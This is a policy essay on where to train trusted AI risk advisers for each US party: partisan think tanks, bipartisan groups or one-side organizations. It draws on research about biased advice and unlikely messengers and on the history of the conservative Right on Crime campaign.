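# Building AI Risk Policy Talent Inside Partisan Think Tanks or in New Organizations

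## The three routes and the problem they are meant to solve

AI risk policy is government policy on severe harms from advanced artificial intelligence: its misuse to make weapons, large cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over AI systems. Officials in both American parties now face decisions about these harms, but few have a technical background, so they rely on advisers. A founder or funder who wants each party to have good advisers must first decide where those people will work. They could join a think tank that one party already listens to, a new organization that presents itself as bipartisan, or a new organization that works with only one party. The decision is hard to undo because it determines who raises the money and who can veto a paper.

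### The routes and their hazards

In the first route, an established think tank with a known political identity (the host institution) takes in a program (the hosted project). The project uses the host's name, staff, donors and legal status instead of its own. Right on Crime, a conservative campaign for criminal justice reform, developed this way inside the Texas Public Policy Foundation.

A standalone bipartisan organization presents itself as belonging to both parties and usually has leaders from each. Four former Senate majority leaders, two Republicans and two Democrats, founded the Bipartisan Policy Center on that model in 2007.

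A one-side organization is also separate and new, but its people work openly within one party or ideological camp. John Podesta, a former chief of staff to Bill Clinton, started the Center for American Progress in 2003 because he wanted a progressive alternative to the conservative Heritage Foundation. Two decades later, the center is itself an obvious place to house a project, so the routes can overlap over time. Some funders build a paired structure, in which two one-side organizations, one for each party, share a parent, funder or strategy.

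All three routes are supposed to produce trusted talent: people with real knowledge of AI risk whom one party's officials will hire, consult and believe. The political scientist E. J. Fagan described a good example from health care in an interview for *How think tanks drive polarization and policy* (Grossmann, 2024). In early 2010, Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate vote, and many of them gave up on the Affordable Care Act. Scholars at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a progressive think tank, wrote a memo with a 13-step procedure for finishing the law through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. They gave it to the Obama White House, and Democrats used it. The scholars knew the procedure because they had recently left Congress's nonpartisan research offices, and they worked for an institution that a Democratic White House trusted.

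A project faces two risks, capture and marginalization. Capture occurs when a host, funder or party decides what the project may conclude or say. For example, a think tank with AI companies among its donors might tell its AI project to drop a paper on developers' legal liability, and the project might comply. Marginalization occurs when the officials a project is meant to inform stop listening, whatever the quality of its work. Congress's own analysts have experienced some of this. In LegBranch's *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks*, Fagan counted witnesses at hearings and found that staff from the Congressional Budget Office, the Congressional Research Service and the now closed Office of Technology Assessment appeared less often as party-aligned think tanks appeared more. The example is imperfect because Congress had also cut those offices' budgets, leaving fewer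 analysts to testify, though the cuts may themselves be a sign that legislators had stopped listening.

### What a party gets from a think tank

Fagan told Grossmann that parties in most democracies control their own think tanks, often with some public funding. American parties need the same services but do not control the partisan think tanks that provide them. A small number of strongly ideological private donors fund these think tanks, whose staff try to influence the party as well as serve it.

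Fagan calls this service "surrogate staff". Think tank scholars draft proposals, brief legislators, testify at hearings and speak to journalists on behalf of one side. They also take government jobs. Before the 1980 election, Heritage wrote a plan for every federal agency. Ronald Reagan gave it to his department heads, and he had hired many of its authors to run those departments. Heritage has written a plan for each presidential election since, most famously Project 2025, and for years it kept a directory of conservative experts for administrations to hire.

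Timing matters as much as access. Heritage's founders were congressional staffers who lost patience with the American Enterprise Institute, then the leading conservative think tank in Washington, when it released a book against subsidies for supersonic passenger jets about a week after Congress had voted on them. The institute's president explained that he had not been trying to influence the vote. The staffers founded Heritage in 1973 to influence votes, with fast research and people to lobby on it. Fagan thinks events set the agenda, rather than such groups, and that the people who benefit are those who already have a finished proposal. He cites Senator Carl Levin and his staff, who had been working on money laundering controls before the attacks of September 2001 and got them into the Patriot Act during the rush to legislate that followed. For the same reason, AI experts need to meet officials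 before an emergency.

Politicians and donors tend to found new institutions after a defeat. In *Devaluing the Think Tank*, Troy (2012) observed that each party has concluded from its electoral failures that it needs new institutions, and has often copied the other party's model. He treats the Center for American Progress as a product of the Democratic losses of 2000. If this pattern continues, Republican donors may be unusually open to proposals in 2027.

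One objection to building inside partisan think tanks at all is that placing AI experts there could help to split an issue on which the parties have not yet settled into opposing camps. Fagan argues that these institutions helped to polarize American politics from the late 1970s on, and LegBranch reports his finding that committees call more think tank witnesses on issues where the parties disagree more. The evidence is correlational, and the causation could run the other way, with committees calling friendly witnesses once a fight has begun. In *White Paper Trail*, a review of Fagan's book, Troy adds a conservative reply, that many scholars went to the new think tanks because universities had become hostile to them. If he is right, conservatives had already stopped trusting the supposedly neutral experts, and a funder who relies on neutral experts today faces the same distrust.

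### Legal forms

The tax code and election law limit what each kind of organization may do. Most think tanks are 501(c)(3) charities, so donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income and foundations can fund them easily. In exchange, these charities may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose any candidate for office.

A 501(c)(4) advocacy group is also exempt from income tax, but its donors get no charitable deduction. It may lobby for its cause without limit and do some election work, as long as election work is not its main activity. It generally does not have to publish its donors' names.

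A super PAC is a political committee that spends money on elections. It can take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, but it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. When a donor is a 501(c)(4) group, the public may see the group's name but never learn who funded it.

Fiscal sponsorship lets people start work before they have their own legal entity. An existing charity keeps the project's accounts and accepts donations for it, which are tax-deductible from the start. The charity usually takes a percentage. It also has legal control of the money and is responsible for how the project spends it, though few congressional staffers could name a group's fiscal sponsor. A hosted project may use much the same legal paperwork, but its staff introduce themselves with the host's name, so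 the host also lends the project its political reputation.

### A field with few conservatives

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many concluded that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, and the movement's donors paid for much of the early research and policy work on that risk.

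That history left the field with few conservatives. In 2024, staff at AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research (technical work on making AI systems do what people intend), surveyed effective altruists and alignment researchers. Shortly after the November election, they wrote in *Making a conservative case for alignment* that more than 98% of respondents did not identify as conservative.

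The figure comes from two online surveys. According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers responded, nearly all after seeing posts on two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The company promised a $40 donation for each eligible response. Respondents reported their own political identification and could write in a label. Two of the effective altruists and four of the alignment researchers called themselves conservative, a total of six out of roughly 375 people, or 1.6%.

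Not all of the non-conservatives were progressive. About 80% of the effective altruists called themselves progressive to some extent, compared with about 55% of the alignment researchers. The others held a range of views, some hard to classify.

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, published the alignment half of the data on 3 May 2024, so by December 2026 the answers are more than two and a half years old and predate Donald Trump's return to office. The respondents were volunteers from two websites. AE Studio sampled the communities from which many AI risk organizations recruit, not policy staff in Washington. In a reply to the forum copy of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a critic with access to much larger and wider samples disputed a different result, on which causes effective altruists favor, and that is reason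 enough not to rely on the exact figures. Still, even if another sample had included three times as many conservatives, the imbalance would be very large.

AE Studio's staff say the Republican lawmakers and aides they met grew receptive once the staff approached them "as authentically in-group". They concluded that more "genuine conservatives" should do the explaining, rather than people pretending to be conservative. This is a company's account of its own lobbying for a research program it also sells. I would not treat it as a measurement, and neither should a funder.

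Republicans already have public voices on AI safety. *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI*, a 2025 op-ed in Townhall, listed Senator Josh Hawley, Governor Ron DeSantis, Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson among those who had joined the fight for it. People who would draft a bill for these politicians and broadcasters, or tell them that a draft will not work, are scarcer. Leicht's *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* described right-wing AI policy as a "nascent field" whose starting instincts conflict: loyalty to small government, suspicion of technology companies, and a wish to protect jobs while staying ahead of rival countries. An adviser from outside the party is badly placed to resolve those conflicts.

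Democrats have a different shortage. A Democratic committee chair won't necessarily know or believe an alignment researcher just because the researcher is progressive, and AE Studio's staff complained that the left too often confused the risk of human extinction with concerns about biased software. Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* went further and argued that Republicans were far better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. Leicht saw the left as more comfortable because it had so far had an answer to every large question in AI policy. That comfort may be a reason to want specialists, if the left's familiar answers about technology companies don't work for the risk of losing control of AI.

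### Washington in late 2026

The White House is Republican and opposes new AI rules. In September 2026, Trump argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies and that restrictions could help China, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported that he also called fears about AI a "hoax".

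Trump's party then lost Congress. National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026) reported that Democrats would hold at least 54 Senate seats and, with votes still outstanding, probably more than 250 House seats from January 2027. Trump keeps his veto, so a federal AI law needs either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which Democrats cannot reach alone.

On 19 November, during the lame-duck session, Representatives George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus is a voluntary group of members with no power to move legislation. This one aims to endorse bills, brief members after AI incidents and connect their offices with outside experts. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists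 26 founding members besides the three co-chairs. Seven of the 26 are Republicans, including three from Utah. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considered the seven notable given the president's position. That seems right, because a Republican who joins takes a risk that a Democrat does not. The seven are also a small group, and they will want experts they can defend to colleagues who did not join.

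### Three outcomes that people confuse

Funders can define success as passing a bill, persuading the public, or giving a party people it trusts. Any of these can happen without the others.

The Affordable Care Act shows that a think tank's idea can become the basis of a law the think tank opposes. In the late 1980s, Stuart Butler of Heritage commissioned a plan to cover all Americans through private insurance by requiring everyone to buy a policy. Republicans took up the idea in the Senate in the 1990s, Mitt Romney used it for his own health care reform, and Barack Obama's administration built a national law around it. Anyone who judged Heritage by the fate of its proposals would have to count that law as a success, even though Heritage opposed it.

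Public support is currently plentiful. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But much of the anger is about local issues. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, traced its effect on key races to opposition to data centers, and voters who oppose a nearby data center don't necessarily support any policy on weapons or loss of control. Smalley also cited midterm polling in which 43% of voters trusted neither party to manage AI. AI safety advocates long neglected the public on purpose. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes years of closed-door work among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach. That access is not the same as trusted talent either, since it can end when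 the policymaker leaves office.

Trusted people are harder to count than votes or poll numbers. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major state AI laws in California and Colorado, will enter the House in January after help from Public First, a pro-regulation funding network. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, lost a Democratic primary in June. Wiener and Rutinel will add expertise only among House Democrats. For a program that trains advisers, the useful signs of trust are more ordinary, such as a committee chair hiring one of its alumni or an office that once took a briefing asking for the same person again.

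Such signs can take years to appear. After Senator Tom Daschle lost his seat, the Center for American Progress took him on, and he spent much of the next four years there working on a health care plan before Obama picked him to run the health department. His nomination failed, but by Fagan's account the plan set out most of what became the health care law.

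## Why officials believe some messengers and not others

When a congressional staffer with no technical background gets a paper calling for mandatory testing of new AI models, and has a week to prepare and a dozen other issues to cover, she will look first at who wrote it. She will also ask whether those people would have written the same thing regardless of the facts.

A conservative institute that opposes most regulation makes a statement against interest if it publishes a paper supporting AI regulation. Such a statement tells readers more because nobody would expect it from a source with those leanings. Conservatives did this when they argued for prison reform through Right on Crime. Similarly, a progressive institute with a long record of defending state AI laws would surprise Democratic staffers if it supported preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides those state laws.

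### Why a biased adviser can be worth hearing

A biased adviser can be more useful to an official than a neutral one, contrary to conventional wisdom. The political scientist Randall Calvert argued this in *The value of biased information* (1985), using a model of a rational official who has to rely on imperfect advice. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) applied his argument to foreign policy. If a hawkish adviser warns against an attack, the warning is stronger evidence of danger than the same warning from a neutral adviser, because everyone knew the hawk wanted to attack.

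Calvert also showed that a rational official should sometimes seek out advisers who share her leanings, a habit known as selective exposure, even if their advice is no easier to get and she takes no pleasure in agreement. Advice is useful to her only if it could change her decision. Suppose she leans against a bill. If an adviser who likes all such bills recommends this one, she will discount his recommendation, and if he advises against it, she was going to oppose it anyway. But an adviser who shares her doubts can change her vote by supporting the bill.

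A Republican office that calls the Heritage Foundation before a university is not necessarily closed-minded, because Heritage's staff may be the only people who could persuade it to change its position. The same is true of a Democratic office that calls the Center for American Progress first.

An adviser's expertise does not fully make up for political distance from an official. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a politically aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first drop the aligned adviser, because the informed one is more truthful when consulted alone. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the informed adviser with the aligned one. Many AI risk specialists are in the informed adviser's position with Republicans, so their greater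 knowledge stops helping them past a certain political distance.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a staffer thinks there is a 30% chance that mandatory testing is needed. She thinks a conservative institute would have a 60% chance of endorsing testing if it is needed and a 10% chance if it is not. For a bipartisan advocacy group that exists to promote AI safety, she puts those chances at 90% and 50%.

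Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. When the institute endorses testing, her belief becomes

(0.30 × 0.6) ÷ (0.30 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.25 = 0.72.

The same calculation for the group gives 0.27 ÷ 0.62, or 0.44.

| Source | Endorses if testing is needed | Endorses if it is not | Her belief after an endorsement | Her belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
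| Conservative institute | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Bipartisan advocacy group | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

The group is more likely than the institute to endorse testing when testing is needed, but its endorsement persuades the official less because she half expected it. The weight of an endorsement depends on how many times more likely it is when the claim is true than when it is false, which is 6 times for the institute and 1.8 times for the group. The group's silence, however, is stronger evidence against testing than the institute's, because if even advocates won't back it, something is probably wrong with it.

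If she recommends a bill only when her belief exceeds one half, the institute can change her recommendation but the group cannot. A colleague in a Democratic office starts at 0.70. The institute's silence lowers her belief to 0.51, still just enough to recommend the bill, while the group's silence lowers it to 0.32. She should therefore pay more attention to the group. Each staffer learns most from the source that shares her starting position, which is a simple case of Calvert's selective exposure.

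The first staffer may suspect that a donor bought the institute's endorsement, so that it would have come regardless of the merits. If she gives this a probability of q, the chance of an endorsement is q + 0.6(1 − q) if testing is needed and q + 0.1(1 − q) if it is not. With q at 0.1, the endorsement raises her belief that testing is needed to 0.59 instead of 0.72. With q at 0.3, her belief rises only to 0.45, and at about 0.34 the institute loses its advantage over the group. A suspected sponsor, as in the case of the advocacy group Humans First, can do so much damage without proof because a one-in-three suspicion is enough to remove that advantage.

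The suspicion doesn't change how the official interprets silence. Her belief still falls to 0.16 when the institute declines to endorse, because an institute that had taken the money would have endorsed. An institute under suspicion can therefore still hurt a proposal by staying silent, even after its endorsement has lost most of its value.

Several assumptions drive these results, and they matter more than the decimals.

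The crossover at 0.34 assumes that she suspects the institute but trusts the group completely. If she applies the same q to both, the institute's endorsement persuades her more at every q below 1. With q at 0.3 for each, the institute's endorsement raises her estimate to 0.45, and the group's raises it to 0.38. A bipartisan organization therefore gains from a rival's funding scandal only if its own funding looks cleaner.

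The example also assumes that the institute can tell whether testing is needed. If its scholars knew nothing about AI and endorsed one proposal in ten at random, their endorsement would surprise everyone but leave her estimate at 0.30. A surprising endorsement is informative only if the endorsers have some ability to tell good proposals from bad ones. A conservative host institution with no AI specialists lacks that ability, and a funder cannot fix this by finding a more conservative host.

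The formula also doesn't include whether the messenger is conservative. If the bipartisan group's probabilities of endorsing testing were 0.6 and 0.1, its endorsement would move her to 0.72 too. To reach those probabilities, the group would have to publicly turn down proposals that its supporters like, often enough for staffers to notice. That is hard but possible for a group that raises money by promoting AI safety.

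Her expectations also change with experience. If the institute endorses one AI bill after another, she may decide that it would back an unnecessary bill with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, and its next endorsement would then raise her estimate that the bill is necessary only to 0.46. If a hosted project's staff support every AI safety bill, their endorsements will soon stop surprising her. After that, a paper from the same staff opposing a popular bill would be more informative than another endorsement.

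Finally, the figures for silence hold only if both organizations looked at the question and chose not to endorse. Think tanks say nothing about most bills because nobody there has read them, so a staffer can infer little from that silence.

### Politicians who act against type

Richard Nixon built his early career on anticommunism and then, as president, opened relations with Communist China. People have since used "only Nixon could go to China" for any case in which the less likely party carries out a policy. *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) offers an explanation, using a model in which politicians know more than voters about the state of the world. They cannot simply tell voters what they know, because voters are also unsure of each politician's ideology. A dove who proposes peace talks may only be following his preferences, so voters can infer more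 from a hawk who proposes them, since he would ordinarily prefer not to.

Cukierman and Tommasi write that popular support for a policy depends on the "policymaker-policy pair". Under some conditions in their model, a party improves its chances of reelection by proposing a policy that is unusual for it. An AI bill that tightened rules on developers could be credible from a Republican committee chair and unconvincing from a Democratic one, while the reverse could be true of a bill that loosened them.

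In a 1997 version of the paper, Cukierman and Tommasi found that policy reversals are more likely after extreme and unusual circumstances, and concluded that they happen infrequently. A funder whose plan needs a surprising Republican endorsement every year is therefore relying on something the model suggests is infrequent.

Whether officials believe a messenger also depends on the kind of disagreement. Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguished issues that depend on information, on which everyone could in principle agree, from issues that depend on values, on which they could not. In their model, politicians can tell which kind of issue they face, but voters cannot. AI risk policy involves both kinds. Whether an AI model can give useful help to someone building a biological weapon is a question of information, and a trusted conservative who says it can may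 settle the matter for other conservatives. Whether the federal government should license private research is partly a question of values, so a Republican can hear support for licensing from trusted experts and still oppose it.

Acting against type can also end a career. *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018) suggests that Republicans who speak up for climate science may persuade people because doing so is rare and politically damaging. Its example of the damage is Bob Inglis, a South Carolina congressman who advocated action on climate change and lost his primary in 2010. An adviser inside a party faces a similar problem on a smaller scale. She has to risk something for her endorsements to carry much information, but if she risks too much, she loses the people she was there to advise.

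### What experiments on voters have found

Political scientists have tested these ideas mostly on the public. In *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (2018), Benegal and Scruggs ran a survey experiment that showed people corrections of false beliefs about the scientific consensus from different partisan sources. Republicans who spoke against their party's interest were the most persuasive. According to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, this was true whatever the respondent's party, and these Republicans persuaded people more than scientists did.

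That ranking is surprising, since scientists are the obvious authority on what scientists think. But the experiment measured belief in a fact, and a voter can accept that climate scientists agree with one another and still oppose a carbon tax. The result therefore applies more to persuading a staffer that a danger exists than to persuading her that a bill is the right response.

In *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, the political scientist Adam Berinsky (2015) reported two experiments on the false rumor that the Affordable Care Act would set up "death panels". He ran the first in May 2010, two months after the law passed, with 1,701 people from across the country, according to EGAP's *How to Handle Rumors*. He randomly assigned them to five groups. A control group read nothing. A second group read a news story containing the rumor. A third read the rumor followed by a correction from the American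 Medical Association and AARP, the lobby for older Americans. The last two groups read the rumor, the correction and a quotation rejecting the rumor, which came from Senator Johnny Isakson, a Republican, for one group and Representative Earl Blumenauer, a Democrat, for the other.

Berinsky then asked whether the law required elderly patients to meet government officials to discuss end-of-life options, including euthanasia. In the control group, 50% rejected the claim. Each correction raised rejection by about ten points over the rumor alone, mostly by persuading people who would otherwise have said they were unsure. The story with Isakson produced the highest rejection rate, 58%.

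People often cite this experiment when they advise finding an unlikely messenger, but among all respondents, the differences between the three corrections were well within what chance would produce. Berinsky focused on the 876 people who had passed two attention checks, because the stories differed in small ways that a skimming reader would miss. Among them, Isakson did better than the others, but the probability of a gap that large arising by chance was about 7% against the nonpartisan correction and 15% against Blumenauer. Researchers usually want less than 5%. Still, Isakson was the most effective source for Democrats as well as Republicans, which simple party loyalty would not explain.

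Both politicians appeared at the end of a story that already quoted two nonpartisan organizations. The experiment therefore measured what a politician adds to neutral experts, but did not test how persuasive he would be alone compared with them.

Berinsky also asked the careful readers whether they supported the law. Support was lowest among those who had read Blumenauer, and significantly lower than among those who had read Isakson. A Democrat defending a Democratic law may have reminded people that the fight was partisan. AI risk groups with mostly progressive staff could have the same effect when they defend a bill in public, even if everything they say is accurate.

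The effect did not last. When Berinsky questioned 699 of the careful readers again about a week later, rejection of the rumor in the Isakson group had fallen by around ten points, and the differences between the groups were no longer distinguishable from chance. His second experiment, with 1,000 people in October 2010, used only Isakson as the source of corrections, so it cannot compare messengers, but the effect of the corrections faded there too. When Berinsky questioned 837 of the respondents again the next month, neither group that had read a correction differed clearly from the group that had read only the rumor.

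He attributes the fading to familiarity. Each time people hear a rumor, even in a rebuttal, they remember it more easily, and they take that ease as a sign of truth. An organization that answers a charge about its donors has the same problem, because the answer repeats the charge.

Unlikely messengers may also have less effect on other subjects. Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied the question during the COVID-19 pandemic and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions*. They also criticized climate studies for often failing to isolate the effect of telling people about a scientific consensus. Together, the experiments support the direction of Calvert's argument, but the effects are small and short-lived.

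### How the two parties use research

Evidence about policymakers themselves is less clear-cut because researchers cannot randomly assign committee chairs to read different reports. Instead, they look at what policymakers cite.

Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, collected 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing documents and about 191,000 publications from 121 ideological think tanks. They matched the references to a database of scientific papers. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Publications from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones. On average, when a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science 196 more times in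 the following two-year term.

The parties also cited different papers. Only 5 to 6% of the papers were cited by both sides, less than half the share expected if party made no difference. That percentage includes papers cited only once, which could not have been cited by both sides. Among papers that congressional committees cited at least twice, 31% were cited by both parties' committees, compared with an expected 59%.

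Different agendas explain some of this, but the gap remained when the researchers compared documents with almost identical titles. In one pair about the minimum wage, the left-leaning Urban Institute cited papers on who gains and loses income, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited papers almost entirely on jobs. They cited 62 papers between them and had one in common. Two AI projects could divide in the same way without misquoting anything, with one citing research on harm to the public and the other citing research on costs to American companies.

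Furnas and colleagues do not conclude that Republicans use less evidence overall. Scientists lean Democratic and may study questions that Democrats care about, which would give Democrats more to cite. The researchers' preliminary finding was that Republican committees did not make up the difference by hearing more witnesses who worked outside universities and research organizations, though the data could be missing other kinds of evidence.

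Trust may be part of the explanation. The same researchers surveyed roughly 3,500 people in and around government, including congressional staffers, civil servants, lobbyists and political journalists. In the survey, 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans trusted scientists at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, and 44% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans trusted them completely. The survey also asked about the National Academies, the country's main official source of scientific advice, which 61% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called very trustworthy.

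So a National Academies report on AI risk would probably be more persuasive in a Democratic office than in a Republican one. It would still be of some use in a Republican office, because most of the Republicans trusted scientists to some degree. A conservative specialist there could vouch for a technical finding that her colleagues already half believe.

Both sides do cite some of the same research. A follow-up study, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), found that think tank publications citing such papers received 37% more citations in later policy documents, after adjusting for topic, year, institution and other differences. The advantage was 65% for right-of-center think tanks and 26% for left-of-center ones. The study is correlational, and better scholars may both choose better papers and write reports that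 more people read. Still, it gives a conservative host a reason to let its AI staff cite research that the left also uses, since it shows no sign that doing so loses them readers.

AI research is poorly placed to be cited by both parties. Computer science papers received bipartisan citations only 20 to 25% as often as Furnas and Wang would expect by chance, and economics papers about half as often. Papers cited by both sides also tended to be older and were less likely to be preprints, which are released before peer review. AI researchers publish many preprints, and policymakers often need the findings within months. Furnas says in Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers* that science becomes more partisan as its topic becomes more political. If he is right, people who want both parties to accept the same basic research on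 AI have a better chance before the parties take firm positions.

When Republicans took over Congress in 1995, they cut its own research offices. Fagan, whose book *The Thinkers* (2024) offers a reason for the cuts, told Grossmann he thinks Republicans expected the neutral offices to give them the wrong answers on matters such as welfare reform, and preferred to call in think tanks. A few years earlier, Heritage had published *The Imperial Congress*, with a foreword by Newt Gingrich. The book argued for such cuts on the grounds that Congress had grown too powerful.

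A party's trusted adviser can still be wrong. Fagan compared think tanks' estimates of what bills would cost or achieve with those of nonpartisan experts, and found that Heritage and the Center for American Progress regularly departed from the experts' estimates in ways that favored their own side. In one report on climate legislation, Heritage assumed that wind and solar power would cost as much in 2020 as in 2010, and by Fagan's account its estimate was about eight times too high. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities never contradicted the nonpartisan experts in the cases he examined, but accepted their figures and explained why progressives should dislike the consequences. A conservative who distrusts those experts would reject Fagan's comparison, but Heritage's wind and solar forecast was bad even without it.

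AI risk projects in both parties should copy the Center on Budget's practice. A Republican project and a Democratic project could accept the same measurements of what a model can do, then disagree openly about whether to respond with a federal agency, legal liability or more spending on defense. Conservatives and progressives need different advisers more for choosing a policy than for measuring what models can do.

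### From voters to congressional staff

The survey by Furnas and colleagues found that, in each party, people in and around government trusted scientists considerably more than ordinary voters of the same party did. A messenger who is more persuasive than a scientist to the public may therefore not be more persuasive to committee staff.

Staffers pay closer attention than voters, though, which should make them react more strongly both to a real surprise and to a suspicion about money. Isakson's advantage appeared among Berinsky's careful readers, and staffers read carefully for a living. They are also more likely to know that an institute has changed its position, and a statement against interest depends on the audience knowing that. The same familiarity with the institute lets them spot a new donor and suspect that money explains the change.

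Staffers also have longer to judge a messenger than the voters did. The voters read one story, and most of its effect faded in a week or a month. A staffer can call the same adviser before every hearing, and she finds out whether the last advice embarrassed her. None of the experiments measured trust that builds through repeated contact. *Partisan Policy Networks*, a study of think tanks and interest groups in Congress, comes closer, using case studies and data on organizations that attach themselves to one party. These organizations gain privileged access to the party's members and, according to the book, add to polarization in the process.

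An endorsement can surprise staffers only if they know the source's leanings. Fagan found that partisan think tanks had mostly left science and technology policy alone, so staffers may not yet know what positions on AI to expect from them. A free-market institute that endorsed mandatory testing would surprise almost anyone. A populist conservative group's endorsement of it would surprise fewer people, now that Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon have publicly argued for AI safety. Among Democrats, the surprising endorsement might be of a measure that AI companies want.

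Unlike survey respondents, a staffer also has to persuade other people. In *Learning and Signalling* (1997), which builds on Calvert's model, policymakers consult experts both to learn what a policy would do and to convince others of its benefits. The best adviser for learning about a policy may be useless for persuading others. A Republican staffer could read a technical paper from a group of effective altruists, find it entirely convincing, and still need a conservative endorsement to cite in the memo to her boss, who will be thinking about how it would sound to primary voters.

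## How Right on Crime worked inside a conservative think tank

In 2010, Republican state legislators who wanted to send fewer people to prison needed a conservative endorsement, because their party had won elections for decades by promising to imprison more. Right on Crime gave them one, and much of its credibility came from the reputation of its host, the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a free-market think tank in Austin, and from work the foundation's staff had already done.

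### Three starting dates

Published accounts differ on when Right on Crime started. State Policy Network, an association of free-market state think tanks, gives 2005, while Right on Crime now describes itself as "born in Texas in 2007". Documents from the time support neither date.

On 17 March 2005, the foundation announced a new Center for Effective Justice and named Marc Levin, an Austin attorney, as its director. A blog post by Grits for Breakfast, *Conservative think tanks stepping up on Texas justice system* (2005), quoted the press release at length, and the quoted text describes a program on Texas justice without mentioning Right on Crime. Texas passed its well-known reforms in 2007, three years before Right on Crime launched. Texas Tribune's *Marc Levin The TT Interview* (2010) still introduced Levin as the center's director on 29 November 2010. Two days later, Right on Crime (2010)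 announced that it would launch officially in Washington on 15 December. In *Testimony of Marc Levin, Esq* (2015), Levin also told Congress that the center began in 2005 and the campaign in 2010.

The foundation therefore ran the program for more than five years before giving it a national brand. Dating the campaign to 2007 credits it with the Texas reforms, which happened before it existed.

### What Levin got from the foundation

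The foundation hired Levin only three years after he finished law school. It had promoted free markets in Texas since 1989, so a Republican legislator could take Levin's advice on probation without wondering whether it came from a liberal group.

The first money also came from the right. Tim Dunn, an oilman and Republican donor, paid for Levin's position, according to *The Conservative War on Prisons* (2012) by David Dagan and Steven Teles, the Johns Hopkins University political scientists who have written the fullest account of the conservative reformers. Dunn had become interested in the issue through the radio broadcasts of Charles Colson, a Nixon aide who went to prison over Watergate and then founded Prison Fellowship, an evangelical ministry to prisoners.

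The foundation promised that the center would help legislators and their staffs during the 2005 session. Jerry Madden, the Republican who had just become chair of the House Corrections Committee, needed that help because he knew little about prisons. He recalled that the speaker told him not to build new ones because they cost too much. Madden and his Democratic counterpart in the Senate, John Whitmire, passed a bill that shortened probation so that officers could concentrate on the people most likely to reoffend. Governor Rick Perry vetoed it, citing prosecutors' objections. *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration* (Dagan and Teles, 2015) recounts that Madden then asked activists on the left and right to revise the bill together.

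### Who deserves credit for the 2007 reforms

In January 2007, state budget analysts projected that Texas would have 168,166 prisoners by 2012, 17,332 more than its prisons' operating capacity (Legislative Budget Board, *Adult and Juvenile Correctional Population Projections*, 2007). The prison agency asked for $523 million for new prisons over the next two years and another $184 million to rent space in county jails.

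On 29 January, Madden and Whitmire held a joint hearing on two alternatives from the Council of State Governments Justice Center, a bipartisan research group that advises states. One relied partly on granting parole more often, and the other on treatment programs and short stays in secure local facilities.

A few weeks later, Levin's *Alternatives to More Prisons Promote Public Safety, Restorative Outcomes, and Fiscal Responsibility* (2007) made the conservative case for both. Levin wrote that probation departments sent 12,000 people a year to prison for technical violations, such as missing a meeting or failing a drug test, and that these people served two and a half years on average. Two new prisons would cost $377 million to build and $600 million to run over ten years. He told legislators that if the alternatives failed, the state could rent more county jail beds and lift its caps on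 private prisons. He also told them that Texas should not hesitate to imprison violent offenders.

The center worked with Democrats too. Senators Royce West and Juan Hinojosa spoke at its January event on Missouri's juvenile justice system, and about a week later they asked the budget board to study whether Texas could adopt the Missouri model. In *TPPF and LBB Figures Show Diversion Legislation Results in Significant Capacity Relief* (2007), the Texas Public Policy Foundation estimated that two of the session's bills would have kept a total of 9,044 people out of prison had they been law since 2003, a figure legislators could repeat in hearings.

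In May, the legislature rejected the new prisons and added $241 million for alternatives, and this time Perry signed. The money was for 4,500 beds in treatment and other facilities and 5,200 places in programs.

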